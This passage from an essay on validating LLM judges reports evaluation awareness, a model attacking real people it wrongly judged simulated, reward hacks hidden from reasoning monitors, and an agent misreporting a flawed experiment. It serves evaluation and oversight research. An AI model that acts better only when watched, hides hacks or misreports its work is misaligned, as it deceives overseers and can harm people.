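The last row has the same three correlations as the medical example that opened this section (0.8, 0.8 and 0.64) and the same partial correlation of zero, so no calculation on these scores and lengths can distinguish the two cases. In the medical example, the judge and the clinicians shared only a liking for long answers, whereas here they agree because both recognise complete answers.

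If agreement remains high after an evaluator controls for length, length can't be the whole explanation. Finding that agreement disappears is less useful, because the evaluator still doesn't know why it did.

AlpacaEval's regression can remove real signal in the same way. Suppose a model answers some medical questions with just the dose, in 40 words, and others with the dose and three necessary warnings, in 120. The judge prefers the answers with warnings. The regression uses the length of the answers but not their content, so it attributes these wins to length and removes them from the model's score. Dubois and colleagues list as a limitation the assumption that evaluators want to compare models as if their answers were equally long. That assumption is reasonable if the extra 80 words are pleasantries, but it's a bad one here because the model couldn't have given the warnings without using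 more words.

Controlling for length makes most sense when answers differ in length mainly because of padding. This is more likely when a judge's verdicts determine a public ranking or are used to train a model, since padding is an easy way to lengthen an answer. An evaluator comparing models that nobody has tuned to the judge has less reason to expect padding, and could publish scores with and without the correction.

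Experiments can separate the two cases better than a regression, but it is hard to write padding that adds no claims. In Chen and colleagues' first attempt, a model lengthened sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which does make a claim. Most annotators thought that 31 of 46 lengthened sentences differed from the originals in how much they claimed. An automatic filter for such phrases reduced this to 5 of 46, but one annotator still objected to most of the additions. That annotator held the defensible view that describing something more precisely changes what a sentence claims about it.

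An evaluator can partly separate the effects of length and completeness by replacing a necessary warning with a harmless sentence of the same length. The score should then fall if the judge responds to completeness and stay the same if it responds only to length. In Zhu's science answers, other sentences had replaced most of the missing statements, so length is unlikely to explain much of Claude Haiku 4.5's high correlation with the correct scores.

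## Claims from safety evaluations

Differences in style, such as length, undermine a safety claim most when harm is rare. Nearly all the answers are then harmless, so a small change in how often the judge wrongly flags them can outweigh a large change in the amount of harm. The developer in the running example has this problem.

### A halving that looks like a fall of an eighth

Suppose that 2% of the new model's answers are truly harmful, compared with 4% of its predecessor's. The judge flags 95% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones. If h is the share of harmful answers, then:

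flag rate = 0.95h + 0.10(1 − h) = 0.10 + 0.85h

| Out of 10,000 answers | New model | Predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 200 | 400 |
| Harmful and flagged | 190 | 380 |
| Harmless but flagged | 980 | 960 |
| Flag rate | 11.7% | 13.4% |

The developer has halved the rate of harm, but the flag rate has fallen by only about an eighth. A model that never gave a harmful answer would still have a flag rate of 10%.

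The false alarms cause this. Missing 5% of harmful answers from both models lowers both rates in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Here is what the developer would see with fewer false alarms and the same misses:

| False alarm rate | Flag rate, new model | Flag rate, predecessor | Apparent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.7% | 13.4% | 13% |
| 5% | 6.8% | 8.6% | 21% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 4.8% | 39% |
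| 0% | 1.9% | 3.8% | 50% |

On the half-harmful validation set, a judge with a 1% false alarm rate would agree with the humans 97% of the time instead of 92.5%. That judge shows a fall of 39% and the other a fall of 13%, though most readers would call both agreement rates excellent.

The example so far assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models. But if the new model explains what is dangerous about a request before declining it, the judge may mistake the explanation for harmful content. If its false alarm rate on the new model is 12%, it flags 13.7% of that model's responses, and the developer concludes that the new model is more harmful when it is safer.

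Flag rates can also mislead when the judge misses a larger share of one model's harmful answers than another's. If a third model gave harmful answers 4% of the time but worded them so mildly that the judge caught only half, its flag rate would be 11.6%, slightly lower than the rate for the model that gives harmful answers half as often. Evaluators can correct flag rates for the judge's errors only if they know its error rates for each model.

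### One flag among many samples

Safety testers often want to know whether a model can be made to give a harmful answer at all. They sample many answers to the same request and count the request as a success for the attacker if the judge flags any of them. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n answers is:

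1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

When testers draw many answers to each request and count the request as a failure if the judge flags any of them, false alarms accumulate. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on about 63% of requests with 100 answers per request. A judge with a false alarm rate of 0.01% would produce about the same failure rate with 10,000 answers per request.

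A judge's errors usually aren't independent, because it may misread the same request in the same way each time. In the extreme case, it would wrongly flag every answer to one request in 100 and no others, so the model would appear to fail on only one request. Testers can't tell from the judge's overall error rate how many requests, between 1 and 63, were wrongly counted as failures. They can find out by reading the flagged answers, which is often practical because they need to confirm only one failure per request.

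### An audit of safety judges

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) studied how much such errors affect published results. They tested four models on 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, using five attack methods that ranged from direct requests to automated searches and repeated sampling. The StrongREJECT judge scored the responses. People then labelled 6,642 of the responses it had flagged, on a scale from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful.

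The researchers tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every pairing of attack and model, so random guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text, but 53% according to a caption. For direct requests, one judge correctly classified 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

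A different cut-off wouldn't have helped much. If a judge's scores are informative, a randomly chosen harmful response should usually score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For one of the judges, the probability that it did ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the attacks on Llama.

Schwinn and colleagues conclude that safety judges do little better than a coin toss when someone is attacking the model, but this is too strong because people labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged. For example, the developer's judge flags 190 harmful and 980 harmless answers from the new model. On a balanced set of 190 harmful and 190 harmless answers drawn from those it flagged, it would be right exactly half the time, since it called them all harmful. Across all 10,000 answers, however, it is right about 90% of the time.

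The selection only partly explains the four judges' low accuracy. A second judge with the same error rates as the developer's but independent errors would be right on 92.5% of that balanced set. The four judges scored far lower, so the audit is good evidence that they share most of StrongREJECT's false alarms, but it doesn't show how accurate they are over all responses. All four are specialised safety classifiers from 2024, so a current general-purpose model with a careful rubric might do better.

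#### Corrected success rates

The researchers corrected an attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. For example, suppose the judge flags responses to 90% of requests under repeated sampling, with 25% of those flags correct, and to 50% of requests under another attack, with 70% correct. The corrected rates are 22.5% and 35%, so the ranking reverses. In one of the paper's comparisons, repeated sampling had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

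This correction is rough. If a request has five flagged responses and each has a 25% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 76%, provided the errors are independent. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request. But if the judge misreads the request itself, five flags are little more evidence than one. The correction also ignores any harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled them.

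The attacks that ran for longer didn't consistently produce responses that people rated as more harmful. A researcher who relied only on a judge's verdicts could therefore mistake an attack that triggers more false alarms for a better attack, or a change in a model's writing style for a better defence.

#### Judges that agree and are wrong

Evaluators who can't afford human labels sometimes rely on agreement between several judges. Schwinn and colleagues tested this with a concordance score:

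S = 1 + p·log₂(p) + (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of judges that call a response harmful. The score is 1 if the judges are unanimous, 0.19 if they split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly. On several of the requests, the average score was close to 1 but the judges were usually wrong.

The judges also made mistakes on the same responses. Three of them had overall accuracies of 51% to 59%, but these fell to between 17% and 30% on responses that all the other judges got wrong. If their errors had been independent, the accuracies would have stayed about the same. Some of these responses may have had the wrong human label, since the researchers checked 90 of the outside labellers' verdicts and agreed with 95% of them. But at most one judge was right on each of 971 responses, far more than labelling mistakes at that rate would produce.

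#### What the human labels count as harm

The labels record whether a model complied, regardless of whether its answer would help anyone do harm. The instructions allowed a response to count as harmful even if its code wouldn't run or its advice would fail in practice, so even the corrected success rates may overstate how often an attack produces usable help. Partial compliance with heavy caveats also counted as harmful, and a judge with a stricter definition could reasonably label such responses differently.

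The paper is also unclear about how many responses were harmful. It reports 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of the total. The counts are probably right and the percentages swapped, because the paper mentions that higher harm scores were rarer. If so, nearly four in five of the flags people checked were false alarms.

### Automated audits of behaviour

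Laboratories increasingly use LLM judges to assess whole conversations. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one model, the auditor, simulates users and situations for the model under test. LLM judges then score the transcripts for problems such as deception and encouraging delusions. Anthropic first demonstrated Petri on 14 models with 111 starting instructions and has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

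Petri's judges pick out the most concerning transcripts for people to read. This helps people catch false alarms but not misses, because they may never read a deceptive conversation that received a low score. StrongREJECT's filter left the same gap in the audit of safety judges.

The most detailed agreement figures come from *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), which describes a related tool that takes a description of one behaviour, such as sabotage, and generates many scenarios meant to bring it out. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

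The researchers labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Agreement was best at the two ends of the scale, which helps with a measure based on a high cut-off. The researchers found no systematic error in the few cases where one score was low and the other high.

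The correlation of 0.86 is encouraging, but it comes from only 40 transcripts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.93. The transcripts covered 12 behaviours, with three or four transcripts for each, so the correlation can't show that the judge is good at recognising sabotage in particular. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the two Claude models probably did best partly because they had refined the prompts in response to those models' mistakes.

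Such a small set is especially a problem for rare behaviours. Even if 20 of the 40 transcripts didn't contain the behaviour and the judge wrongly flagged none of them, its actual false alarm rate could be as high as 14%. If a model sabotaged its task in 1% of conversations, false alarms at that rate would far outnumber the real cases.

A second test in the same work is better evidence. The researchers instructed models to show ten unusual traits, without telling the auditor or the judge, and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom gave clearly different scores for nine of the ten traits. For the tenth, self-promotion, the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. The test shows that scores rise when a known behaviour is present, although a model told to display a trait may be easier to catch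 than one that hides it.

The scores also depend on the auditor. For a model instructed to become increasingly peppy, GPT-5 as auditor produced a gap of about one point between the altered and ordinary models, while the other auditors produced gaps of about six. Human agreement with the judge can't correct for this difference. GPT-5 seldom brought out the trait, so a human reader could agree with the judge on every one of its transcripts and still conclude that the trait was barely there.

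### Models that suspect a test

An audit is meant to predict how a model will behave with real users, but it can mislead if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations when it suspects a test and in 11% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of audit conversations but only 10% of real ones, the audit will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2%, while the rate with real users is 10%. This error would remain even if the judge labelled every transcript correctly and human raters agreed with every label.

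Current models often consider whether they are being evaluated. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of the runs of one test, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. AISI's own post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. The technical report behind the post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

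A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility, so the 96% doesn't show that the model behaved differently. Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 come closer to measuring this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator used tools that read a model's internal states to look for signs that it believed it was being tested. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that this belief was connected to a concrete choice. 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

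cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the belief changed those choices, either in direction or in size. This is a reasonable complaint. If the model was merely more polite in 43% of the audit, the results might still predict its behaviour in use, but if it refrained from deception they wouldn't. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes.

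A model can also behave worse when it believes its situation is simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) investigated an incident in which the model attempted a cyberattack on real people who had no part in the test. In simulated repeats of the incident, the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

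A model that suspects it is being tested could therefore behave either better or worse in an audit than it does in use. Even so, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad behaviour in a test seriously when the model reasons that the situation is simulated, and their evidence supports this. A model that attacks people because it has wrongly decided they are imaginary could make the same mistake after release. An audit that finds no bad behaviour needs more support, because the evaluator also has to rule out that the model behaved better because it suspected a test.

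More realistic scenarios might reduce the problem. For the second version of Petri, Anthropic rewrote the starting instructions by hand and added a classifier that checks for realism. It tested both changes on ten models. These changes address extrapolation more directly than collecting more human labels for the same transcripts, because human readers see the same artificial conversations as the judge.

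### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

Some judges also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. This can reveal a reward hack, in which a model earns a high score during training by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. For example, a model might write that it will make a program print the expected output without doing the calculation. But a model can also do this without mentioning it in its reasoning.

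Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), contains evidence that training can encourage models to leave hacks out of their written reasoning. In a small training run that wasn't part of any released model, the training process put pressure on the model's reasoning. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but hacking-related features of the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

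These figures show how a judge and human readers could agree on the wrong trend. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, from 100 to 126, the number mentioned in the reasoning would fall from 89 to 80. A judge that counted only the mentioned hacks would report a decrease of about 10%, and so would people who read the same reasoning. They could avoid this error by also examining the solutions, as Google did, but only for hacks that leave signs in the solution.

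Some released models have also been trained by accident with pressure on their written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT) to the training reward, and that the error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This doesn't show that those models hide more of their shortcuts, since the effect may depend on how strong the pressure was and what it rewarded. But an evaluator who wants to rely on a model's reasoning needs to know how the developer trained the model, which the transcripts don't show.

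### A well-validated judge and the claim it supports

Agreement still has some value as evidence for safety claims. In *SciIntBench*, pairs of annotators had kappas of 0.852 to 0.894, and the judges' kappas with the majority label were about as high. The main effect was also large. Averaged over 16 models, the refusal rate for requests for research misconduct fell from 79.4% with the most overt wording to 28.3% with the most covert.

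The judge's errors can't account for all of that 51-percentage-point gap. GPT-5.5, the main judge, disagreed with the majority of annotators on about 92 of the 1,000 audited responses. Even if all 92 errors had been among the 200 most overt and 200 most covert cases, and every one had exaggerated the gap, correcting them would have narrowed it by only 46 points. Refusals are also common enough that the judge's false alarms don't dominate the results, whereas they do when harm occurs in 2% of answers.

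The researchers also checked whether the judges favoured models from their own companies. GPT-5.5 recorded refusals by OpenAI's models about one percentage point more often than Claude Opus 4.7 did. That difference is trivial compared with a gap of 51 points, but it could change the ranking of two models with nearly equal refusal rates.

The agreement therefore supports the specific claim that these models refused single requests for help with misconduct much less often when the wording was covert. Calling every failure to refuse a breach of research integrity also requires assuming that the rewritten requests still asked for misconduct. The model Claude Fable 5 rewrote the requests to produce the most covert versions. If some rewrites turned misconduct into something a careful scientist could reasonably ask for, helping would be right, but both the annotators and the judges would still record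 compliance.

*SciIntBench* doesn't test long collaborations or models that use tools. It argues that a model that fails to recognise misconduct in a single exchange is unlikely to cope well with more complex work. This is plausible for models that did badly, but a high refusal rate is much weaker evidence that a model is safe to work with. A model could refuse a direct request to invent data and still drop inconvenient results forty steps into an analysis without being asked.

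## Claims from capability evaluations

Capability evaluations mostly avoid the problem of rare harm, because good and bad answers are both common. But they often need a more skilled judge. Almost anyone can see that a model has refused a request, while checking a tax memo or a proposed scientific law can take as much expertise as producing one.

### Four evaluations checked against experts

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, uses GPT-4.1 to grade whether a chatbot's response meets criteria on matters such as emergency referrals. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the data used to validate this grader. In that data, 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts of "met" or "not met" on 29,511 cases, each consisting of one criterion applied to one response. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as often as they agreed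 with each other, 55% to 75% of the time in both comparisons.

The physicians' agreement with each other is a low bar, though. Two physicians judged nearly every case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of all verdicts were "met", two people giving verdicts at random in that proportion would disagree on 35%, so the physicians' kappa was only about 0.36. GPT-4.1 did show some skill. Its macro F1, which averages how well it identified "met" and "not met" cases, was 0.709, while a grader that always answered "met" couldn't score above 0.5.

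Some of the disagreement among physicians may be avoidable. When a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement more than doubled, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. With clearer test questions, a model grader's agreement with physicians might be stronger evidence that its grades are valid.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work, covered 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compared a model's deliverable with a human professional's without being told which was which. On 220 tasks, they rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the human's 47.6% of the time. OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Both figures use this measure:

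agreement = 1 − |H − A|

H is the expert's verdict and A is the grader's. Each is 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is, and 0.5 for a tie. A grader that called every pair a tie would therefore score at least 50%. The automated grader scores 15.7 points above 50% and the experts score 20.8 points above it, so the grader's margin is about a quarter smaller, a larger gap than "within 5%" suggests. Patwardhan and colleagues base their main results on the human verdicts and don't consider the grader a full substitute.

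*MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents, uses the same measure, but its raters answered an easier question, whether each deliverable passed or failed a list of criteria. People can agree that a spreadsheet contains the required totals while disagreeing about its quality. Across 50 tasks, the judge agreed with people 96.2% of the time, and people agreed with each other 99.8% of the time. Human agreement is also much higher than in GDPval, so the judge's 96.2% is probably due in large part to the easier question.

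*MKA* describes this as 96.4% of human agreement. The judge differed from a human rater on 3.8% of criteria, about 19 times the 0.2% on which the raters differed from each other. Most of the judge's disagreements are probably its own mistakes, but it is still a good grader for these criteria.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, test models on 118 problems from six scientific disciplines. In one test, a model proposes a formula for real data, and an LLM judge checks it against requirements from the literature, such as never giving a negative value. In the other, the model runs experiments on a simulator, and a second judge compares its formula with the hidden law that generates the results. A third judge decides whether a formula that a model wrote from memory matches the published one.

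Five experts labelled 135 items for each of the three judges without seeing that judge's verdicts. The judges' kappas with the experts' majority label were 0.82, 0.84 and 0.77, all within the range of kappas between pairs of experts.

In all four evaluations, agreement supports the scoring inference. It doesn't support the others:

| Evaluation | Raters and items | Judge–human agreement (between humans) | Claim about the judge | Inference left without support |
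|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 186 physicians, 29,511 cases | 55–75% (55–75%) | Agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other | Extrapolation from meeting the criteria to helping patients |
| GDPval | Experts in each occupation, 208 of 220 tasks | 65.7% (70.8%) | A cheaper but limited stand-in for experts | Extrapolation to jobs where workers must find out what the client wants |
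| MKA | Three raters, 50 tasks | 96.2% (99.8%) | Comes close to human agreement | Decision to use the work, which may have faults the criteria don't cover |
| Scientific laws | Five experts, 135 items per judge | Kappa 0.77–0.84 (similar range) | Reliable enough to score the whole benchmark | Extrapolation to research where nobody supplies the variables |

### How much the agreement can support

The scientific-law results show that high agreement with experts can support a specific capability claim. GPT-6 scored 14.2 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5 at recovering hidden laws, on a scale with five levels 25 points apart. For judge error alone to produce that gap, the judge would have to place GPT-6's formulas one level too high on 57% of the problems while grading GPT-5.5 correctly. That much error is unlikely with a kappa of 0.84, although the experts checked answers from only nine of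 the 14 models and the error rate could be higher for the other five.

GPT-6 led by only 1.1 points on scientific validity (95% confidence interval −2.9 to 4.9), and Huang and colleagues don't claim an improvement there. A fairly small difference in how the judge treated the two models could have produced the whole lead.

Some evaluators also ask experts to approve a judge's scores, which is an easier test to pass. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders first scored answers to business cases themselves and then reviewed the judge's scores. The graders called 96% of the judge's grading acceptable or mainly acceptable, but only 40% of its scores were within ten percentage points of their own, compared with 46.7% for pairs of human graders. The Spearman correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores was 0.54. The paper sensibly claims only that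 the two sets of scores point in the same direction, and warns against reading the results as exact agreement.

### Grading better work than the judge could produce

The practical case for using LLM judges here is strong. In GDPval, experts made nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 across 220 tasks. At an hour each, evaluating one model takes nearly a working year of expert time. Few organisations could repeat this for every new release.

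A judge also doesn't have to be as capable as the model it grades if it can see the answer. GPT-5.4-mini judged the hidden-law test, where it scored 43% itself and GPT-6 scored 72%. It could grade GPT-6 because it could see the hidden law, and comparing two formulas is much easier than discovering one. When GPT-5.4-mini had to choose among its own formulas for real data without the validity rubric or test results, 60% of the time another candidate was better than its choice on fit or validity and at least as good on the other measure.

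Many capability evaluations have no such answer key. Suppose a judge grades mathematics by solving each problem and accepting only answers that match its own. It can solve 70 of 100 problems. The evaluator validates it on an older model that solves 50 of those 70 and never makes the same mistake as the judge. The judge then grades two other models:

| Model | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepts | Agreement with experts |
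|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, used for validation | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| New model, stronger than the judge | 90 | 70 | 80% |
| Copy of the judge | 70 | 100 | 70% |

The judge performs perfectly in validation, but then scores a copy of itself 30 points higher than a model that solves more problems. It rejects 20 of the stronger model's correct answers because it can't solve those problems itself, and accepts 30 of the copy's wrong answers because it makes the same mistakes.

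Real judges usually do better than this, since checking an answer can be easier than finding it. A judge that can't write a program may still run one and see whether it works. This advantage is smaller when the hard part is noticing an error.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested models on its own work. In the first round, in October 2026, six models each had one attempt at 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, with about the same context that a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. GPT-6 Astra didn't suspect the setup and presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A judge that read only the write-up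 would see a clear result supported by numbers, and would have to suspect the setup to grade the work correctly.

The two best models in that round met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every output. Even if a judge reproduced the 65% exactly, the score would not show that the models could do about two-thirds of the job.

The second round, in November, also shows that a benchmark score may not carry over to real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met Epoch's standard for employees. The test is demanding, but it covers only one organisation's work and standards.

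### Judges that prefer their own work

An LLM judge may also favour work that resembles its own. In a comparison between AI and human professionals, this bias could put the AI work ahead when expert graders would prefer the professionals' work.

GDPval's grader, which uses GPT-5, may also show self-preference, as Patwardhan and colleagues suspect. It agreed less with experts on work from strong OpenAI models. This is partly because strong models' work is closer in quality to that of human professionals, and the experts also agreed less with each other on these close comparisons. But the grader came closest to the experts' level of agreement on models from other companies, which is harder to explain by the difficulty of the comparisons.

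Using a stronger judge may not reduce self-preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability didn't reduce it and could make it worse. This fits the mathematics example, where the judge favoured its copy because they shared mistakes. A more capable judge would make fewer mistakes, but its copy would still make the same ones.

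An AI judge's preference for AI-written work isn't always bias. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper in which an AI judge preferred AI-written reviews of research papers to reviews by well-paid experts. Former journal editors, who also compared the reviews blind, mostly agreed. Without their verdicts, a sceptic could reasonably have dismissed the judge's preference as bias.

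A checkable rubric also limits how much a judge can favour its own outputs. GPT-5.4-mini graded its own formulas in the scientific-law benchmark, where it was one of 14 models tested. Its grades ranked it 13th on both scientific validity and hidden-law recovery. Self-preference may still have raised its scores slightly, but not enough to place it among the leading models.

### Systems tuned to their judge

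Agreement can also fall after a judge passes validation, because developers change their systems in response to the judge. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* with search systems from a 2024 shared evaluation. They reordered each system's results using Umbrela, an LLM judge that rates how relevant a document is to a query. The reordering improved the results, according to labels from human assessors.

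Umbrela was much worse at judging the reordered systems, disagreeing with the human assessors about which system was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate for the original systems. Assuming no ties, Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 minus twice the share of pairs that the two sets of labels order differently, fell from above 0.82 to 0.64. Twelve reordered systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela's labels but 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels.

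A developer could use Umbrela, make a real improvement and still report a misleading score, because the agreement with human raters was measured correctly on the original systems but no longer applies. Dietz and colleagues' experiment is an extreme case because the same judge ordered the results and graded them. Training a model on a judge's verdicts could have a similar effect even if the judge isn't part of the finished system.

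*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes how a field's public ranking could increasingly measure how closely each system follows the judge. Developers adopt the judge's signal because it works, so more and more of the ranked systems use it. Adding judges or varying their prompts helps only until developers build the new judges and prompts into their systems too.

The article's claim that human judgement is the one thing developers can't build in is slightly too strong. Developers can train a model on past human ratings, as Arena did with its users' votes, but they can't include people's verdicts on responses that don't exist yet. The article's recommendation to collect fresh human judgements on each new set of systems is therefore sound.

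### Replacing the judge

An evaluator might replace a judge because developers have learned to satisfy it or because a newer model is available. Scores from before and after the change are then hard to compare. Suppose a model scores 60% with the old judge and its successor scores 68% with the new one. If the new judge would have given the first model's responses 66%, the improvement is two points, not eight. To check this, the evaluator only needs to have the new judge grade the first model's saved responses.

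Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared judges on four datasets while keeping the responses fixed. They tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, four successive MiniMax releases and two other models. These are the shares of verdicts that matched the labels:

| Dataset | Smallest Qwen3 | Largest Qwen3 | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
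| LLMBar (misleading pairs) | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM (general pairs) | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena (human votes) | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict (technical answers) | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

No judge was best on all four datasets. The largest Qwen3 model was far better than the smallest on LLMBar but no better on PandaLM. An evaluator who switched to the largest model because of the LLMBar result might therefore gain nothing on a different kind of task.

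Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases, only two showed a clear improvement, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up. None of the new MiniMax releases was clearly better than the one before. They may still have been better, and the study didn't include the strongest judges available, but evaluators shouldn't assume that a newer release will agree with people at least as well as the model it replaces. The latest MiniMax release still changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

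## Evidence that would support a judge-based claim

The developer in the running example wants to claim that its new model is safer than its predecessor and fit for release. Its evidence so far is that its judge agreed with human raters on 92.5% of 400 answers from older models. The developer could collect most of the missing evidence at a reasonable price, and some of it for less than the 400 labels cost.

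### Whether harm scores measure harm

The scoring inference needs evidence that the judge responds to harm rather than to something that often accompanies it. Psychologists had the same problem with personality tests. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) noted that a test can be invalid because it correlates too highly with tests of other things. They cite a test of social intelligence whose parts correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with each other, and usually correlated at least as highly with parts of a general mental test.

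To build a multitrait-multimethod matrix, researchers measure at least two qualities by at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table. Suppose the developer has human raters and the judge score 300 answers for both harmfulness and rudeness:

| | Humans: harm | Humans: rudeness | Judge: harm | Judge: rudeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: harm | (0.85) | | | |
| Humans: rudeness | 0.30 | (0.80) | | |
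| Judge: harm | **0.60** | 0.55 | (0.95) | |
| Judge: rudeness | 0.35 | **0.65** | 0.80 | (0.95) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, and the bold ones compare the two methods on the same quality. An ordinary validation would report only the 0.60 for harm. Campbell and Fiske ask for more:

- The bold correlations should be clearly above zero and reasonably large. These are.
- Each should be higher than the correlations between different qualities measured by different methods. The 0.60 only just beats the 0.55 between the judge's harm scores and the humans' rudeness ratings.
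- Each should also be higher than the correlations between different qualities measured by the same method. Here the judge fails, because its harm scores follow its own rudeness scores (0.80) more closely than they follow the humans' harm ratings (0.60).
- The qualities should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever method measures them. Checking this takes at least three qualities.

The human raters treat harm and rudeness as mostly separate, with a correlation of 0.30, so the judge probably marks rude answers as harmful. If the new model is more polite, its flag rate could fall without any change in harm.

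Human ratings can fail the same test. Campbell and Fiske mention a 1920 study in which ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voice quality. In another study they cite, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

The two methods should be as different as possible. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones. Agreement between two LLM judges with the same rubric is closer to reliability. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, reports that LLM judges agreed closely with each other about defence but much less about harm, and it treats validation by human experts as a separate requirement. For medical answers, a good second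 method would be to have a pharmacist check each dose against a reference work. If raters are already reading the answers, scoring a second quality takes them little extra time.

In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied the matrix to SummEval, a collection of human-rated news summaries. Different experts' coherence ratings correlated at 0.69 to 0.81, but each expert's own ratings of coherence and relevance also correlated at 0.65 to 0.71. Coherence scores from G-Eval, an early judge based on GPT-4, correlated at 0.65 with the experts' coherence ratings and at 0.75 with both their fluency and relevance ratings. With only 17 summarisation systems, that gap could be chance, but an evaluator who checked only coherence would have seen a respectable 0.65 and no sign of a problem. For factual consistency, Xiao and colleagues preferred an older metric, SummaQA,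 to G-Eval because SummaQA responded only to consistency, even though it agreed slightly less with the experts.

### Verdicts that depart from the rubric

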